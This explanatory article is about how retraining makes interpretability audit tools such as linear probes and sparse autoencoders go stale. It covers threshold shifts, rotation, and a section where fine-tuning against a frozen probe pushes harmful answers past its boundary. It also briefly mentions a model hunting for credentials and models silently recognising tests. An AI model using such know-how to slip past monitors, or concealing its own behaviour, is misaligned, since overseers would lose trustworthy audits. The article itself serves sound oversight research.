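# Revalidating interpretability audit tools after a model is retrained

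## What are interpretability audit tools fitted to, and what changes when a model is retrained?

In an interpretability audit, auditors examine an AI model's internal computations as well as its outputs. They look at the computations because the model's text can leave out what matters. For example, a model may process a conversation as a staged safety test and never mention testing in its answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes auditing as an investigation into whether a model is misaligned, meaning roughly that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Most auditing tools are themselves machine-learning models. Researchers fit them to numbers recorded from one saved version of the audited model, and the developer then usually goes on training that model.

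### Activations, checkpoints and training stages

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Audit tools usually take this vector from the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied models whose vectors had between 3,584 and 5,120 entries.

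The vector that a text produces at a given layer depends on the model's weights, the billions of parameters that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those weights from one point in training. When training resumes, the weights change, and the same text produces a different vector at that layer, with the same number of dimensions.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document every stage of training for one family of open models and release the checkpoints from each. The model is first pretrained to predict the next token over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Two shorter stages follow, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, the other on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

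Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that receive a high reward, for instance because a program has confirmed that the answer is correct. For the largest Olmo 3 model, the base stages took about 47 days in total and post-training about 9, but the team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. A tool fitted to one checkpoint may therefore have to work on many successors within a couple of weeks.

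Developers can also use distillation, which means fine-tuning a base model on text that a stronger model wrote. The distilled models in Tsatsos's study had learned from about 800,000 such samples. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts all these methods by where the training text comes from. Supervised fine-tuning and the usual form of preference training use text from outside the current model, while reinforcement learning uses text the model has just written. Recent systems combine several methods in sequence, so "retraining" can mean anything from a light adjustment to a long series of stages with different data and goals.

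### Probes

To make a probe, a researcher collects prompts with labels such as "harmful" and "harmless", runs them through the model, records the activation x for each at one layer, and fits a linear classifier. The fit produces a weight vector w, with one entry for each entry of x, and an offset b. For a new prompt the probe computes

score = w·x + b

where w·x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. A few hundred labelled prompts are enough, according to Tsatsos, and the probe costs almost nothing to run, because the model computes x anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the last step. They convert the score to a number between 0 and 1 and flag the prompt if that number exceeds a threshold. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, its main language model, to catch misuse.

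The weights, offset and threshold are the obvious fitted parts, but others are easier to overlook. Tsatsos first standardises each entry of x by subtracting its average over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation, so the probe includes averages and standard deviations from one checkpoint. Tsatsos also chose the layer by trying every one and keeping the one that best separated safe from unsafe prompts. In one model this was usually layer 17, 18 or 19, but with a slightly different set of training prompts it was layer 27.

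The probe's designer also has to choose which tokens to read. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt, while Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, reads only the final one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared an average over the whole prompt with a moving average of token-by-token scores. They also tried appending a question about whether the prompt is harmful and reading the activation at the end of it. This last design depends on the checkpoint in a second way, because the probe works only if the model gathers the relevant information at the end of the question.

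Only the part of x that lies along w affects the score, so a modest change in activations along w can alter the score substantially even though a large change at right angles to w has no effect.

### AUC, recall and threshold

Suppose an auditor tests a probe on four harmful and five harmless prompts, with the threshold at 5.5. The first row of the table gives the scores on the checkpoint where the researcher fitted the probe. The other two rows give invented results for the same prompts, each after a different kind of retraining.

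| Checkpoint | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | AUC | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 7, 6, 3 | 5, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.9 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Every score falls by 3 | 6, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 1, −1, −2, −3 | 0.9 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Scores change places | 9, 5, 2, 1 | 7, 6, 4, 3, 0 | 0.5 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On the original checkpoint, the harmful prompt scores higher in eighteen of the twenty possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.9. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that score above the threshold, which is three of four on the original checkpoint. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that score above it.

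In the second row, the ranking and AUC are unchanged, but the probe now misses three out of four harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would restore the original result exactly. Shire and Kim (2026) explain in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so an update that shifts every score equally leaves it unchanged even as prompts cross the threshold. The operator still believes the old setting works. In the third row, recall has fallen just as far, but no threshold will help because the scores no longer carry any information about harm. The probe raises three flags there, the same number as on the original checkpoint, so an auditor who only counted flags would not notice the change.

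Reporting recall at a 1% false-positive rate, a common practice, can hide the failure in the second row. If the evaluator recomputes the 1% threshold on each checkpoint, the threshold moves with the scores, whereas a deployed threshold stays fixed. Evaluators still have good reason to use a low rate. Cunningham and colleagues consider ordinary AUC unreliable for systems that can tolerate very few false alarms, because it averages over many settings that nobody would use, and they measure performance only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

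### Steering directions, dictionaries and verbalizers

Steering directions are used to change a model's activations, whereas probes only read them. A steering direction is usually calculated by subtraction. Tsatsos, for instance, takes a model's average activation over unsafe prompts, subtracts the average over safe prompts and rescales the result to length one. Tsatsos only measures this direction, but an auditor can add such a vector to the residual stream while the model is running and observe how its behaviour changes.

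The strength at which to add a steering direction has to be found by trial on a particular checkpoint. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports steering with a direction for "unsafe and risky code" in a case where the model had been hunting for login credentials. Amplifying the direction made the model search less, because it more often stopped and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering suppressed it. A steering result therefore applies to a direction at a given strength.

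A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each active feature's strength by a stored vector and adds up the results to approximate the original activation. Training adjusts both so that the approximation is close and few features are active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the features are labelled later, by inspection, and that a label that performs well may fail when the data change. Typically a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes down what they have in common. An audit tool built on a sparse autoencoder can also have a threshold. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic searched for features that matched a list of concepts such as deception and reward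 hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), then flagged transcripts on which a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

An activation verbalizer produces sentences instead of scores. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained verbalizers without questions or known answers. They started with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. They first fine-tuned the pair on text summaries, then rewarded descriptions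 that let the reconstructor closely approximate the original activation. The finished pairs recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Such a verbalizer depends on its checkpoint because it starts from that checkpoint's weights and is trained on activations from one of its layers. Its descriptions can be wrong even on that checkpoint. In one example from Anthropic, a description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims.

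| Tool | Parts fitted to one checkpoint | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Weights w, offset b, standardisation, layer, choice of tokens, threshold | A score, and a flag above the threshold |
| Steering direction | The vector, its layer and token positions, its strength | A change in behaviour |
| Sparse autoencoder | Encoder, decoder, feature labels, layer, any flagging threshold | A few active features |
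| Activation verbalizer | All the weights of the verbalizer and reconstructor, layer, scaling of the input | A passage of text |

### Stale tools and clean audits

Nothing forces an auditor to replace these parts when the model changes. Retraining normally keeps the architecture, so the new model still has a layer 18 whose vectors have the same number of entries, and the old probe runs on them without an error. An auditor who keeps using the probe relies on what Tsatsos calls the preserved-representation assumption, that the new model represents the concept similarly enough to the old one for a classifier fitted to the old model to keep working. This assumption holds for some probes but not for others.

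A tool is stale when it no longer tracks its target because the model has changed since the tool was fitted. Duan applies the term to probes, counting a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more as a big drop and treating a probe as no longer usable if its AUC is below 0.70 on the new checkpoint. The invented probe in the second row of the scores table passes both tests but no longer works for an auditor who acts on its flags, which is a reason to count the threshold as part of the tool.

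Revalidation means testing whether the tool still tracks its target on the new checkpoint. Recalibration means changing the tool so that it does. The change can range from a new threshold to a complete refit. Realignment, which maps the new model's activations back towards the old ones, falls between the two. Revalidation has to come first because it shows whether the tool needs repair and what kind of repair could work.

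This matters most when an audit is clean, meaning that no flag survives review. The auditor would like to conclude that the model probably lacks the property in question, or shows it only rarely. That conclusion assumes that the tools would probably have flagged the property if it were there, which is a claim about their recall on the checkpoint under audit. If the auditor measured recall only on an earlier checkpoint, the assumption is a guess, though perhaps a good one.

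Anthropic ran automated audits of Claude Mythos Preview and removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation. Its system card reports that in 83.0% of the remaining turns, neither the model's text nor its activations showed any sign that it thought it was being tested. Another 7.6% showed such signs, and the rest were unclear. Tools that missed every sign would have produced a figure higher than 83.0%, so that figure is evidence that the signs were absent only to the extent that the tools would have detected them in the versions Anthropic examined.

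You also can't reliably tell from a tool's scores that it has gone stale. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from a model's activations, then added artificial noise to the activations. The classifier's AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Its confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its mistakes. The noise pushed many scores across the decision boundary without reducing their magnitude, and a linear classifier turns any large score, right or wrong, into a confident answer. Sahoo and colleagues did not retrain a model, and they caution that real updates may move activations differently, so the experiment is little evidence of how often tools go stale. They conclude that detecting such failures requires fresh labelled examples at every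 model update, which they say is uncommon in production.

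## How can retraining move a concept away from a fixed tool?

A model's behaviour can stay the same while its internal representation of a concept changes. In a two-layer linear network, for example, the first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A to produce an activation, and the second multiplies that activation by a matrix B to produce the output. If A becomes MA and B becomes BM⁻¹, where M is any invertible matrix, the output doesn't change because BM⁻¹MA = BA. But every activation is now multiplied by M, so a probe fitted to the old activations receives different numbers.

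*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies deep linear networks of this kind. When the weights drifted at random among settings that all compute the same function, a linear decoder (in effect a probe) fitted at the start quickly stopped working well. Transformers contain non-linear steps that rule out many choices of M, and real training doesn't change weights at random, so we can't use this result to estimate how far a language model's representations will move. But it does mean that stable behaviour is poor evidence that an old probe still works.

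Retraining can move a concept away from a fixed tool in five ways. The table shows how each affects a frozen probe, which the auditor applies unchanged to the new checkpoint, and a refitted probe, which the auditor trains again on the new checkpoint's activations.

| Change | AUC of the frozen probe | Flags at the frozen threshold | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept's direction rotates | Falls, slowly at first | Usually more misses | Works |
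| All activations shift along w | Unchanged | Too few or too many | Works |
| Activations shrink or grow | Unchanged if the scaling is uniform | Too few or too many | Works |
| The same feature fires in new contexts | Depends on whether the test prompts include those contexts | Errors concentrated in those contexts | Works if its training examples cover them |
| The information disappears | Falls towards 0.5 | No better than chance | Fails too |

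A new probe can still read the concept unless the retrained model has lost that information. So when a frozen probe fails, the auditor knows that the probe no longer works, but not yet whether the model still encodes the concept.

### Rotation

Suppose the activations of harmless prompts and of harmful prompts each form a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ in every direction. The centres lie d′ standard deviations apart, so d′ measures how well the model separates the two classes. The best linear probe has a weight vector w pointing from the harmless centre to the harmful one. If w has length one, harmful prompts score d′σ higher than harmless prompts on average, and the scores within each class have standard deviation σ.

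Subtract the score of a random harmless prompt from that of a random harmful one. The difference is Gaussian with mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2, because the variances add. AUC is the chance that it is positive:

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Now let retraining turn the line between the two centres by an angle θ, without changing its length or the shape of the clouds. The frozen w picks up only the part of the gap that lies along it, which is d′σ cos θ. The scores still have standard deviation σ, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. The frozen probe is left with a separation of d′ cos θ, which gives the formula that Tsatsos also derives:

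AUC = Φ(d′ cos θ/√2)

The next table shows this calculation for d′ = 2.5. The last column gives recall at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, assuming the harmless cloud does not move.

| Angle | Separation left | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.50 | 0.96 | 57% |
| 30° | 2.17 | 0.94 | 44% |
| 60° | 1.25 | 0.81 | 14% |
| 80° | 0.43 | 0.62 | 3% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 1% |

A refitted probe would reach 0.96 in every row. The cosine changes slowly near 0°, so a 30° turn barely lowers the frozen probe's AUC. Recall falls noticeably more, because a strict threshold lies in the part of the distribution where a small loss of separation matters most.

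Real clouds aren't round, and then the angle between the centres is not enough to predict the damage. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of each class, which records how widely activations vary in each direction, and let v be the weight vector of the best probe on the new checkpoint. The frozen probe keeps this share of the separation that v achieves:

share kept = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

For round clouds, the share of the available separation that the frozen probe keeps is cos θ, or 87% when the centres turn by 30°. If they turn by 30° into a direction in which each class varies twice as much as it does along w, the frozen probe keeps 96%, because the new direction is too noisy to help a refitted probe much. If each class varies only half as much in the new direction, the share is 65%. The frozen probe has the same AUC in both cases, but a refitted probe would improve on it more in the second.

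*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) studies a weighted cosine of this type, using the covariance of the test data. It cites Ying and colleagues, who found that the measure predicted a probe's AUC on new data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. Their work changed the data but not the model. As the paper acknowledges, the measure also requires a reference probe fitted to labelled examples of the new data, and an auditor who has those examples can test the frozen probe on them directly. The plain cosine is a rough guide at best. After distillation had turned the relevant direction by 30° to 35°, Tsatsos found that frozen probes kept 88 to 98% of the available separation, more than cos θ predicts.

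### Movement at right angles to the probe

A probe's score changes only when the activation moves along w, because a change of δ in the activation changes the score by w·δ. An activation with 4,096 entries can therefore move in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the score. Shire and Kim calculated that a random direction in a space of this size has an average absolute cosine of about 0.012 with w. A shift in a random direction therefore moves the score by roughly 1% of the shift's length.

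The direction in which fine-tuning moves activations isn't random, though, and seems to depend on the purpose of the fine-tuning. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the same Mistral 7B base model on general instructions and, separately, on safety data, for 25 steps each. They measured how far the average activation of harmless prompts moved at the probe's layer, after standardising each entry. It moved 29 units with the general data and 51 with the safety data, in both cases almost at right angles to w. Multiplying each distance by the cosine of its angle with w gives the part that affects the score, which is about 0.04 units towards the harmless side for the general data and about 2.1 towards the harmful side for the safety data. At the frozen threshold, the share of harmful prompts that the probe flagged rose by 4 percentage points with the general data and 27 with the safety data.

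Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side of the space that the probe treats as harmful, but they don't claim to have shown this. Each figure comes from a single training run. If they are right, safety probes are most vulnerable to updates meant to improve safety.

Measures of overall similarity between two checkpoints can mislead for the same reason. Centred kernel alignment compares the activations of two models on the same prompts and gives 1 when their structure matches. Shire and Kim found that it was at least 0.993 between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B at every layer they examined, yet the frozen probe's false-positive rate more than tripled.

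### A shift past the threshold

If harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful prompts score 2.5, both in standard deviations, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts has to be at 2.33. That is just below the harmful average, so recall is 57%. If retraining then lowers every score by 1.5, the harmful average falls to 1.0, which is 1.33 standard deviations below the threshold, and recall drops to 9% while AUC stays at 0.96.

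False alarms fall too, from 1 in 100 harmless prompts to about 7 in 100,000. An operator who looks only at the flags could easily mistake this for an improvement. A shift in the opposite direction is much easier to notice, because if every score rises by 1.5, recall reaches 95% but the probe also flags 20% of harmless prompts.

Shire and Kim made 18 comparisons between an older and a newer public checkpoint, each time setting the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the older one. On the newer one, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.0% to 15.1%, between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. AUC never changed by more than 0.006 in any comparison.

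The only large decrease was between v0.1 and v0.2 of the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, where recall fell from 74% to 37% while AUC went from 0.978 to 0.973. If the spread of the scores had stayed the same, a downward shift of about one standard deviation would produce this drop in recall, so the shift of 1.5 in the worked example is plausible. Mistral also changed settings such as the attention window in v0.2, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

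Recall rose in all ten comparisons where false alarms doubled, so those probes became a nuisance but did not miss more harm. That is mildly reassuring, but in eight of the ten the older checkpoint was a base model and the newer one read its prompts without chat formatting, which is not how people use a chat model. The probe missed more harm in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate how often this happens.

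The same arithmetic applies to a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder typically computes a feature's strength as a weighted sum plus an offset and replaces negative results with zero. Zero therefore acts as a built-in threshold, and a downward shift in the result can switch a feature off entirely.

### Rescaling

Retraining can also make activations longer or shorter. Standardising the inputs doesn't protect a frozen probe from this, because the probe still divides by the old checkpoint's standard deviations. In the worked example, if all scores shrink by a fifth towards the harmless average, recall falls from 57% to 34%. If they grow by half, recall rises to 83% and the false-positive rate to 6%. AUC stays at 0.96 in both cases, since multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. If some entries of the activation grow more than others, the best direction for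 separating the classes changes, and the frozen probe can lose AUC.

Shifts and rescaling tend to occur together. To find out how much each contributes, Shire and Kim took the old scores of harmless prompts, shifted and rescaled them to match the new mean and standard deviation, and calculated the resulting false-positive rate. In their first set of updates, the actual rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in 120 combinations of update and layer. The calculated rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate in 103 of these, but in only 32 when they shifted the scores without rescaling them. In a second set of updates, the corresponding counts were 17 and 9 out of 22.

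An auditor who moves a probe's threshold by the average shift in its scores after retraining will often still have the wrong threshold. How many harmless prompts the probe flags depends on the tail of their score distribution, and a change in spread moves that tail even when the average stays the same.

### The same feature in new contexts

Retraining can change how a model uses a direction without changing the direction's orientation or scale. According to Tsatsos, Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift and found that a base model's features remain relevant in the chat model built from it but fire in different patterns.

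Suppose a feature fires on requests for help with violence, and safety training makes it fire equally strongly on innocent requests that contain violent words, such as how to kill a computer process. If these make up 5% of harmless prompts, the false-positive rate of the probe in the worked example rises from 1% to 3.8%, while AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.94. It is worse for an audit if the feature instead stops firing on one category that makes up a fifth of harmful prompts. Recall within that category is then 1%, although overall recall falls only from 57% to 46%, which might look tolerable.

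An auditor who reruns an old test set will miss a change in a feature's role if the set doesn't contain the affected contexts. Shire and Kim report results consistent with this. After Phi-3-mini was updated to Phi-3.5-mini, the frozen probe's false-positive rate on an ordinary set of harmless prompts rose by a factor of only 1.2, and AUC barely moved. But the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which deliberately contain alarming words. Scores alone can't establish that a feature changed its role, but they show that the effect of an update can differ greatly between kinds of prompt.

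A refitted probe can regain accuracy by giving weight to other features that still distinguish the two kinds of request, but it needs training examples of both kinds. If the researcher refits it on the old prompts, it may rely on the same feature as before and make the same mistakes.

### Loss of the information

If retraining makes the harmful and harmless activations overlap in every direction, no linear probe can separate them. An auditor can distinguish this change from the others because both the frozen probe and the refitted one fail.

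Retraining appears to rarely erase the concepts that researchers have tested. When Shire and Kim refitted their probes on updated checkpoints, the median change in AUC from the original probes was 0.002, and the refitted probes scored slightly higher in all eight comparisons between a base model and its instruction-tuned successor. They also cite Duan's experiments, in which refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUC that frozen probes had lost. Duan could also repair stale probes by realignment without any labels, which would have been impossible if the information were gone. These tests all covered properties that are useful for a chat model to represent, such as harmfulness or the presence of personal data. A concept that becomes useless during training might not be preserved.

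A poor result from a refitted probe doesn't prove that the model has lost the concept, because the model may have moved the information to another layer or token, or may encode it in a way that a linear probe can't read. A good result can also mislead. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared prompts that call for reasoning, such as mathematics problems, with prompts that call for factual recall. Probes fitted to a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning both reached an AUC of 1.00, but a classifier that used only the words of the prompts reached 0.99. A probe could do nearly as well on any checkpoint that represents the words of its input, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the model still has a concept of reasoning as opposed to recall. Checking a refitted probe against a text-only classifier takes little compute.

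### Training that pushes on the probe itself

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tracks a shift and a rotation step by step. Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen fine-tuned models to be less harmful, using a probe's scores as the only signal about harm. They used a version of Llama 3 8B that had lost its tendency to refuse and a version of Mistral 7B that had never had that tendency. At each of 50 steps, the model answered harmful and benign prompts, the probe scored the activations at layer 19, and the training algorithm adjusted the model to lower those scores. A second term in the objective kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to its original ones.

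In some runs the researchers kept the probe frozen. The scores of harmful and benign answers fell together until the harmful ones lay on the benign side of the probe's fixed boundary, so the probe stopped flagging them even though they were still harmful. A linear probe fitted after training could still separate the two classes, with an AUC at the best layer of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

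In other runs they updated the probe after every step, so that training always pushed against the current version. The probe's weight vector turned by up to about 90° from its starting direction. According to the rotation formula, the original probe would then perform at chance. That is an upper limit on the damage, because refitting can also turn the weight vector when several directions separate the classes about equally well. Harmful answers became less common in these runs, and fresh probes still reached 0.87 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama.

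The probe's weight vector w was part of the training objective, so every step pushed activations along w, the only direction that affects the probe's score. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such push, so the experiment doesn't measure ordinary drift. It does show that a few dozen steps can defeat a linear probe without making the concept any harder to read. A developer who trains against a frozen probe should not use the same probe to audit the result.

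### Why reinforcement learning may move representations little

How much ordinary training moves activations seems to depend on the method. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of public models before and after reinforcement learning, which they define to include preference training. They found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed, counting changes of up to 0.00001 as none. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% had not changed.

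They attribute the difference mainly to the training text. Small adjustments are enough to make some of the model's own answers, or text close to them, more likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning often uses text the model would have been unlikely to produce. Explicit penalties for moving away from the original model had little effect on how many weights changed.

Changing only a small number of weights doesn't guarantee a small change in activations. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changed weights were spread across nearly all the weight matrices, and that the update to each matrix had almost full rank, so it could move activations in almost any direction. The movement therefore has to be measured directly, and most measurements show that it is small. Tsatsos compared activations prompt by prompt and found cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 between base models and checkpoints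 trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. Shire and Kim found that the frozen probe's false-positive rate stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its earlier value in four later post-training steps, which used preference training or reinforcement learning. In the one supervised fine-tuning step they tested, on the base model OLMo 2 7B, the rate rose almost sixfold, though the prompts also gained chat formatting at that step.

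Nabi's 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model is an exception. After reinforcement learning, the direction that separated reasoning from recall had an average cosine of about 0.45 with the old one (an angle of about 63°). This is one model, and Nabi took the retrained checkpoint from a public repository instead of training it, so other differences between the two checkpoints may have contributed to the change. The result is still reason enough to test a probe after reinforcement learning as well.

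## When does a probe fitted on an earlier checkpoint still work?

Refitted probes nearly always work, because retraining rarely removes the information they read. Frozen probes are much less predictable. Duan found that light fine-tuning lowered the AUC of about 45% of frozen probes by 0.05 or more. Tsatsos found that the AUC of frozen probes barely changed after much heavier training. The amount of training therefore can't fully explain the difference. The kind of training, the property the probe detects, the token it reads and the measure of success could also matter.

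### Light updates to two chat models

Duan fitted linear probes for four properties of a prompt on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The harmfulness probes separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and the privacy probes detect personal information. The refusal-compliance probes separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar. The high-stakes probes separate high-stakes from low-stakes versions of the same synthetic prompts. Duan fitted each kind of probe at six layers, on five subsamples of the training prompts, then froze the probes and tested them after twelve kinds of update to the models.

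Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's weights or activations in fewer bits to reduce the resources needed to run it. Another six used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a light form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them. Duan trained LoRA adapters on general instructions, on safety data and on rewriting text to remove personal information, and tested each both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The last update, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on top of a quantised model.

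Some quantised versions of Gemma were unavailable, which left 2,520 comparisons. Each gives a frozen probe's AUC on the same held-out prompts before and after an update. Every probe started with an AUC of at least 0.75.

| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all five forms | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
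| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning doesn't depend on the cutoff. At every cutoff Duan set between 0.03 and 0.07, fewer than 7% of the quantised comparisons crossed it, while more than 35% of the fine-tuned ones did. One unlucky training run doesn't explain the gap either, since three safety adapters trained from different random seeds gave median changes within 0.024 of each other.

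The 43% is not the chance that a new probe will fail. Duan's 95% interval of 40% to 47% treats the 720 comparisons as independent, but they come from only two models, four properties and three adapters. Separate and merged adapters broke almost exactly the same probes, and QLoRA broke many of them too. Some combinations of property and layer seem vulnerable to almost any fine-tuning, while others seem fairly safe.

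Duan used this regularity to predict which probes would fail before testing them on the new model. The predictor uses the type of update, the property, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and some measurements of the old activations. For a held-out family of updates, its predicted changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real ones, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a held-out model, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64, so the predictor was hardly better than the table. Duan recommends it for deciding which probes to test first but says it must not replace the test.

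Duan also repaired the stale probes by mapping the new checkpoint's activations back to the old one's. For each model, update and layer, Duan fitted the map on activations from the same unlabelled prompts run through both checkpoints, then applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. Of 216 comparisons, 111 needed repair, and the method repaired them all. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. This criterion is lenient, but the privacy probes far exceeded it. They had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and mapping restored them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of activations made the probes worse.

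### The size and kind of the update

Tsatsos fitted probes to four base models and applied each to two successors, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from the same base. The probes did not fail, which is evidence against the idea that heavier training does more damage.

The prompts came from XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that use the same alarming words. One prompt asks how to kill a Python process, for example, and its counterpart asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos tested every probe on types of prompt absent from its training data. In the table, the rotation is the angle between the old and new directions from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

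| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: frozen / refitted | Rotation | Chat: frozen / refitted | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 / 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 / 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 / 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 / 0.948 | 17.1° |

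The frozen probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and the rotation angle did not predict the change. Distillation rotated the direction by more than 30° in every family, yet the frozen probe's AUC was slightly higher on two of the four distilled models than on the base model. The rotation formula predicts only a small loss at such angles. Tsatsos also built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt is longer than the median, and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. Distillation therefore seems to rotate directions in general by about 30°.

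These results don't rule out a modest loss. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval extends to a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow because the tests share training prompts. But a second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, gave similar results, with changes of −0.015 to +0.053.

On OR-Bench, the frozen probe improved on all four chat models, but on two of them a refitted probe improved much more. On the Qwen2.5-14B chat model the frozen probe reached 0.755 and the refitted one 0.815, and on the Llama chat model they reached 0.693 and 0.752. The new checkpoints had become easier to probe, and the frozen probes picked up only part of the gain. An auditor who compared a frozen probe only with its own past score would not notice this gap.

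Pretraining changes a model even more than distillation does. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a benchmark question correctly. Their best design is a small transformer that reads every layer. When fitted to Olmo 3 7B after 200,000 training steps, it had an AUC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the final one, more than a million steps later. On Apertus-8B, another open model, the AUC fell from 0.781 to 0.743 over about 2.2 million steps.

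A probe that Liu and colleagues built as a LoRA adapter on the model's own weights lasted less well, with its AUC falling from 0.674 to 0.568 on Olmo. They think that the adapter had learned corrections to particular weights, and that further training then changed those weights. The ordinary linear probe, the kind auditors mostly use, had an AUC of only 0.581 on the checkpoint it was fitted on, so it had little room to fall. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes a design that kept its performance better than standard probes after model updates. It reads the angles between the model's activations and those of a fixed set of example prompts, instead of the activations themselves.

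Liu and colleagues conclude that the link between a model's activations and its success stays the same during training. That seems too strong, because questions that are hard for an early checkpoint tend to be hard for a later one, so a probe could keep much of its score just by detecting hard questions. They compare their probes with a prediction from the model's loss, but a classifier given only the question would be a more informative baseline.

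The kind of training matters. Quantisation was nearly harmless in Duan's experiments, and Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning changed a frozen probe's AUC by at most 0.002, on checkpoints whose activations had barely moved. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study that tested frozen probes across the post-training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B and found that most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared after the supervised stage.

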